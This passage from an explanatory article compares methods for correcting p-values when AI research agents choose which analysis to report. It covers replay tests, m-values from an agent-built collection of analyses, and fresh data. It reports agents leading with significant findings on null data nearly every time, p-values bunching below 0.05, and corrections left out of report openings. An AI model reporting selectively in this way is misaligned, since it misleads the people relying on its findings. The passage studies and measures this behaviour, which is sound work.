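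This result depends heavily on the number of unfavourable matches, which was two. The corrected p-value would be 1 with none, 0.45 with one, and 0.17 with four. Gunsilius and colleagues therefore put a confidence band around the corrected p-value, and their replay test counts a finding as significant only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% band is below 0.05.

The multiplier does not measure how much an agent searched. In one check, GPT-6-Luna received a menu of 108 regressions on immigration and welfare and one of three fixed rules for choosing among them. All three rules led to the same regression on the full data, which had a p-value of 0.026.

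| Rule | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always report one named regression | 1.00 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 | 1.38 | 0.035 | 0.038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant, otherwise the most negative alternative | 14.31 | 0.366 | 0.350 |

The second rule searches the whole menu every time but needs only a small correction. It selected the named regression in 16% of the favourable replays and 11.5% of the others, presumably because the other regressions used much of the same data and tended to do well in the same replays. Under the third rule, those shares were 99% and 4.5%. The replay estimates were close to the exact values, but the researchers calculated those values from subsamples too. The comparison therefore does not show that a correction learned from subsamples is right for the full data.

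### How well it performs

The null-data experiments, in which Luna almost always led with a significant finding, are a better test. The table also includes the versions in which the job programme really raised employment.

| Data | Luna's own p-value significant | Replay test significant | Test fixed in advance significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated programme with no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% | 5% by design |
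| Real studies with a placebo treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% | 5% by design |
| Programme raises employment by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Programme raises employment by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The first two rows are a large improvement, but 5.1% is only five of 99 datasets. That count is compatible with an underlying false positive rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

With the smaller effect, the replay test missed half of the cases. Part of the loss comes from the 12 datasets on which Luna led with an outcome that the programme had not changed. On the rest, the replay test was significant 56.3% of the time. The number of replays may also matter. The researchers used 240 per dataset here, which gave a false positive rate of only 2.0% on simulated null data, so the test was stricter than it needed to be. The rate reached 5.1% with 640 replays per dataset, but they did not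 report the test's power at that number.

On 19 of the 99 null datasets, none of the 640 replays chose the original analysis again, so the formula gave zero divided by zero. The convention is to treat such a finding as not significant. If the only matches are favourable ones, the corrected p-value is 1. When there is no effect, both outcomes help keep the false positive rate low. But a real finding would also be judged not significant if the agent reached it through an analysis it rarely chooses. This is more likely with a vague request such as "find me something interesting", which lets the agent choose almost any analysis.

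The corrected p-values are also imprecise. On the null data, their 95% intervals had an average width of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.44 without the cases that had only favourable matches. Even so, the evidence of selection was clear. Where the researchers could calculate a multiplier, its median was 19, with a typical lower limit of about 7. A reported p-value would have to be below about 0.003 to stay significant after being multiplied by 19.

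### What has to be true

The agent must describe its work truthfully, so its program has to do what the agent says it does. The agent must also judge correctly whether two descriptions match, because even a few wrong matches can change the answer, as the invented counts show. Gunsilius and colleagues call this assumption "trust your agent" and recommend that a stronger model check a weaker one's matches. The assumption is not safe for every agent, since mismatches between paper and code were the most common fault that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in their benchmark. The agent must also not try different ways of calculating the p-value for the same analysis and choose one by its result.

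Selection also has to be stable, so that the multiplier from small samples carries over to the full data. This can fail when the agent has other analyses to choose from. An effect's z-statistic shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so in a subsample a tenth as large, it falls to about a third. Suppose the programme has a real effect on training, with a z-statistic of 3 in the full data. The agent might well choose training over employment there, but in the subsample the z-statistic would be about 1, and the agent might ignore training. More replays would not help, because they only measure the subsample multiplier more precisely. A multiplier that is too large makes the test too cautious, while one that is too small lets false findings through.

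A further difficulty is that every subsample comes from a dataset that has already led the agent to this analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort the agent's choices. For subsamples of size m from n units, and an analysis that the agent chooses with probability ρ, the distortion in any selection probability is at most

√( (m / 2n) · ln(1/ρ) )

This limit goes to zero as the subsamples become a smaller part of the data. But with subsamples of one-tenth of the data and an analysis that the agent chooses 1% of the time, it is 48 percentage points. The limit covers the worst possible agent, and the false positive rates above suggest that the real distortion is much smaller. At realistic sample sizes, most of the support for the method therefore comes from those experiments, which all used one agent, rather than from the theorem.

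The data must also consist of independent units, such as participants in a trial. Related observations have to stay together, so a subsample of a household survey would contain whole households. Gunsilius and colleagues exclude time series and spatial data.

Finally, the user must have written the prompt without regard to the data and not changed it afterwards. If she asked for another look because the first answer was dull, her choice is part of the selection, and a replay can't reproduce it. The model and harness must also stay the same. Companies retire models, and Luo and colleagues found that one system's default model was no longer available. If a journal asks for a replay two years later, it may be impossible to run.

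### The minimum wage and immigration

Gunsilius and colleagues applied the correction to two questions whose true answers are unknown. For the minimum-wage data, Luna compared how non-manager staffing changed in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, allowing for differences between restaurant chains. It reported that the minimum-wage increase had added 2.97 full-time-equivalent employees per restaurant. Card and Krueger's main regression, which included managers, had given 2.30 (p = 0.055). The researchers then repeated the exercise with three other agents.

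| Agent and question | Reported p-value | Multiplier | Corrected p-value | Upper end of band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna, minimum wage | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra, minimum wage | 0.028 | 1.79 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, minimum wage | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, minimum wage | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.042 |
| GPT-6-Luna, immigration | 0.012 | 2.42 | 0.030 | below 0.05 |

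On the minimum wage, the three GPT agents reported smaller p-values than Sonnet, but only Sonnet's finding passes the replay test. Sonnet kept choosing the same analysis whether or not it looked good, so its p-value needed no correction. The GPT agents' modest multipliers are enough to push their p-values of 0.025 to 0.028 to the edge of significance. In Luna's replays, p-values also bunched just below 0.05, a pattern familiar from human research.

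The immigration finding comes from the pro-immigration request. Luna decided at the start to look only at the six welfare outcomes in the data. Its lead finding was that support for helping the unemployed was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale for every additional 10 percentage points in the immigrant share of the population. Despite this limit on outcomes, when that analysis looked at least as significant as the original, Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose it as it was overall.

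The finding still passes the replay test. A Bonferroni correction for the six outcomes would have raised its p-value to 0.074. The replay correction raises it less because Luna fairly often chose this outcome even when the result was weaker.

These two applications are less well justified than the simulations. The theory requires the subsample to be a small fraction of the data, but the subsamples contained 150 of 410 restaurants and 16 of 46 countries, each more than a third. Treating countries as independent units is also debatable, since neighbouring countries often share economic conditions and political history.

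The correction changes the p-value but not the estimate. If Luna tends to choose analyses with large estimates, then 2.97 employees is probably too high, and readers still see that number. Gunsilius and colleagues say that a corrected range for the effect is possible in principle but would take more computation.

### Why agents' own corrections fall short

Most agents already correct for multiple testing without being told to. When they led with a significant finding on null data, Sol and Sonnet corrected it every time, Claude Opus 5.5 did so 96% of the time and Luna 58%. But the corrected p-value appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of these reports, depending on the agent, so a hurried reader would usually miss it.

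The corrections could be much too large or too small for an individual analysis even if the agent had fixed its list of tests in advance. Bonferroni's guarantee covers all the reports the agent might write, taken together, rather than each analysis separately. Suppose an agent chooses among ten analyses and reports the tenth only when its p-value is 0.01 or lower. If there is no effect, the p-values it reports for that analysis are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01, so 40% of them are 0.004 or lower. A reported p-value of 0.004 should therefore be corrected to 0.40, but Bonferroni would correct it only to 0.04.

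The same multiplication by ten is far too strict for an analysis that the agent would have reported anyway. Sol's minimum-wage finding is closer to this case. Sol's correction for 26 tests raised the p-value to 0.70, while the replay correction gave 0.053.

Agents also correct inconsistently. Gunsilius and colleagues took 49 simulated datasets with a moderate real effect, in all of which Sol had chosen employment after 12 months as its lead analysis. Sol corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and did not correct at all in the other nine. The effect remained significant in 30 of the 49 runs. The researchers then applied their own correction, ranking each p-value among those from 51 runs on null data in which Sol had chosen the same analysis. With this correction, the effect remained significant in 39 runs, including all 30 in which it was significant under Sol's approach.

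The nine extra findings had p-values between 0.003 and 0.02. In three runs with p-values in the same range, Sol kept its findings only because it had not applied a correction. The comparison with null runs requires generating fresh null data, but it shows that the agents' corrections can discard real effects as well as miss false ones.

### How unusual is the finding among other analyses?

The m-value of Miao and colleagues takes the dataset as given and varies the analysis. Write t₀ for the reported result, such as a z-statistic, and T for the result of an analysis drawn at random from a declared collection. Then

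m = 2 × min{ Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀) }

If 10% of the collection gives a result at or below the reported one, the m-value is 0.20. A small value means few acceptable analyses give anything so extreme. If the reported result is a random draw from the collection, its m-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A method called the Agentic Bootstrap builds the collection. A language model writes short descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs, plus a neutral one. Agents given these descriptions analyse the data as in the belief experiment, and every statistical model that passes the review for major errors joins the collection, whether or not the agent reported it. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 passed. This cost about $100, and the collection can be reused for any number of reported findings on that question.

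The central 95% of these models had z-statistics from −5.3 to 2.9. Their estimated effects spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single model, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty than the sampling of respondents did.

Miao and colleagues then computed m-values for 897 analyses that the 42 human teams reported. Of these, 13.5% were in the most extreme 5% of the collection, and 1.8% in the most extreme 1%. One analysis by an anti-immigration team had a z-statistic of −12.2 and an m-value of 0.03, so about 66 of the 4,392 models had a result that low. Among the statistically significant human analyses, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant models.

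They see this as consistent with substantial selective reporting, and that may well be right. But about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried, and some of these may be in the tail for that reason alone.

A second collection, built with OpenAI's Codex, gave nearly the same ranking of the human analyses. For 93% of the analyses, the m-values from the two collections fell on the same side of 0.05. That figure overstates the agreement, because only 13.5% of the analyses were below 0.05 in the first collection, and the 7% on which the collections differed is about half that number.

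### A rare analysis may be the right one

The m-value depends on who builds the collection and how. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding an extremely anti-immigration researcher to the descriptions would produce more negative estimates, so an anti-immigration finding that had looked extreme could look ordinary even though neither the data nor the finding had changed. Miao and colleagues accept that the value depends on the harness, the beliefs and the prompts, and say that anyone who reports an m-value must also fix and report this procedure.

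Newer models may create a different problem, a narrower collection of analyses. If they ignore the beliefs in their descriptions, as Sonnet 5.5 and Luna did, opposing descriptions no longer spread the agents across the range of possible analyses.

An unusual result can also be correct. Suppose only 2% of agents comparing rich and poor countries adjust for the fact that richer ones attract more immigrants. If that adjustment turns the estimate strongly positive, the best analyses in the collection will have m-values of 0.04 or less. The review for major errors helps only if it rejects the other 98%.

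Statisticians have disagreed about this kind of summary for some time. In a multiverse analysis, a researcher runs many defensible specifications and shows all the results. According to *IPMAN* (2026), a paper on how to display such analyses, the method's 2016 proponents did not intend it to produce a single value for the strength of the evidence, though they suggested ways to calculate one. The same paper describes an analysis with 3.6 billion specifications that seemed to show that findings in political science were fragile. Removing most of the unjustified specifications made the estimates more stable.

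*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) does not treat how often a result appears among the specifications as a probability. It also requires all the specifications to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. The immigration collection mixed outcomes such as health care, housing and jobs. If immigration affected support for only one of these, a correct analysis of that outcome could look extreme because analyses of the others found no effect.

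### Four numbers for one finding

These methods can give very different results, as they do for Luna's immigration finding. Gunsilius and colleagues also computed the finding's m-value, using 811 models from 60 sessions with pro-immigration, anti-immigration and nonpartisan requests.

| Number | Value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reported p-value | 0.012 | How often chance alone would give such a result if Luna had fixed the analysis in advance |
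| Bonferroni for six outcomes | 0.074 | A cautious limit on how often the best of six fixed tests would look this good by chance |
| Replay-corrected p-value | 0.030 | How often chance alone would give such a result when Luna chooses this analysis |
| m-value | 0.23 | How extreme the result is among other analyses of the same data |

The last two numbers are consistent. About 12% of the 811 models had a z-statistic at least as negative as Luna's, so the finding was not unusual, but Luna chose it partly because it was strong.

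A large m-value gives little protection against chance. All the models in the collection use the same respondents, so a chance pattern in the sample can push most of them in the same direction and make a false finding look typical. The replay correction is designed to address this risk, but it does not detect when a result depends on a debatable choice that the agent makes every time. An agent that always used the same badly chosen measure of immigration would have a multiplier of 1.

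The m-value is more practical for published work because it needs only the data and the reported result. It can be used on papers by people, or by agents that no longer exist. A replay correction needs the original agent and must be redone for every finding. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 640 replays would cost about $1,075, though the price would vary with the model and task.

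### Compared with new data

A simpler way to deal with selection is to run the agent's code, unchanged, on data that played no part in the choice. When the simulated programme worked, Luna's code gave a significant result more often on new data than the replay test did on the original data. With the smaller effect, the rates were 67.9% on new data and 49.5% for the replay test. With the larger effect, they were 98.0% and 87.9%.

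New data also give an estimate that selection has not inflated, without any assumptions about how the agent chooses. But each new dataset in this comparison had another 2,000 participants. A real trial of that size could take a year or more, while replays can begin as soon as the agent has finished. For the minimum-wage question, nobody can go back to 1992 and survey the same restaurants again. A researcher could study a later increase in another state, but a different result there might reflect different conditions rather than a mistake in the first study.

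Running the same program on new data also repeats any flaw in the program's design. If Luna's regression confuses the effect of immigration with that of national wealth, it will probably do so again in the next wave of the survey, even though the new p-value will be valid. Other analyses of the same data can reveal the problem if at least some of the agents adjust for wealth.
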